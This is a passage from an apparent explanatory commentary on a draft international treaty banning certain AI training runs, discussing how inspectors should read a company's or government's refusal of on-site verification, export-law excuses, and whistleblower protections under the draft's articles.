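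The inspectors may conclude that they cannot verify the site and that a banned run is a serious possibility. They may also conclude that the state has broken its duty to accept monitoring, because Article VII requires continuous on-site verification at declared clusters without a council vote. The refusals do not show how large any run was, what kind of model it produced, whether the company or the army was responsible, or whether the state has other secret sites.

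### A firm's refusal and its government's

The company in this example might refuse inspection on its own initiative, to protect its methods and customers. Its refusal would then be evidence about the company, but not yet about the state. Under the draft, the government must open sites to inspectors and prevent banned training by anyone in its territory. A government with the legal power to make the company admit inspectors can therefore show good faith by using that power. If it doesn't, the refusal counts as the government's own.

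Conversely, a company may be willing to admit inspectors while its government forbids it, in which case inspectors can infer nothing about the company from the refusal. American export law is a milder restriction, under which a company may need a licence before it shares controlled technology with foreigners. Turkey made a similar argument about its statistics law at the World Trade Organization. If a company cites export law, inspectors can ask whether it applied for a licence. The excuse is weak if it never applied. If it applied and was refused, the excuse is good, and inspectors can put the question to the government instead.

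A government may not know what the company did. Iraqi scientists concealed the dumping of anthrax from their own leaders, and a company facing heavy penalties would have a similar motive to mislead its government. The draft allows for this by requiring a government that discovers a banned run to report and stop it. A government that does so should face less suspicion than one that helped hide the run, even if the company had refused inspectors for months.

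Employees may be able to show which of the two is responsible. Article X would protect staff who report violations in good faith, offer them asylum and cancel any confidentiality agreement that would silence them. A company therefore could not use trade secrecy to stop an engineer from telling inspectors about a banned run. Dismissing the engineer for telling them would be retaliation against a witness, which the government would have a separate duty to prevent.
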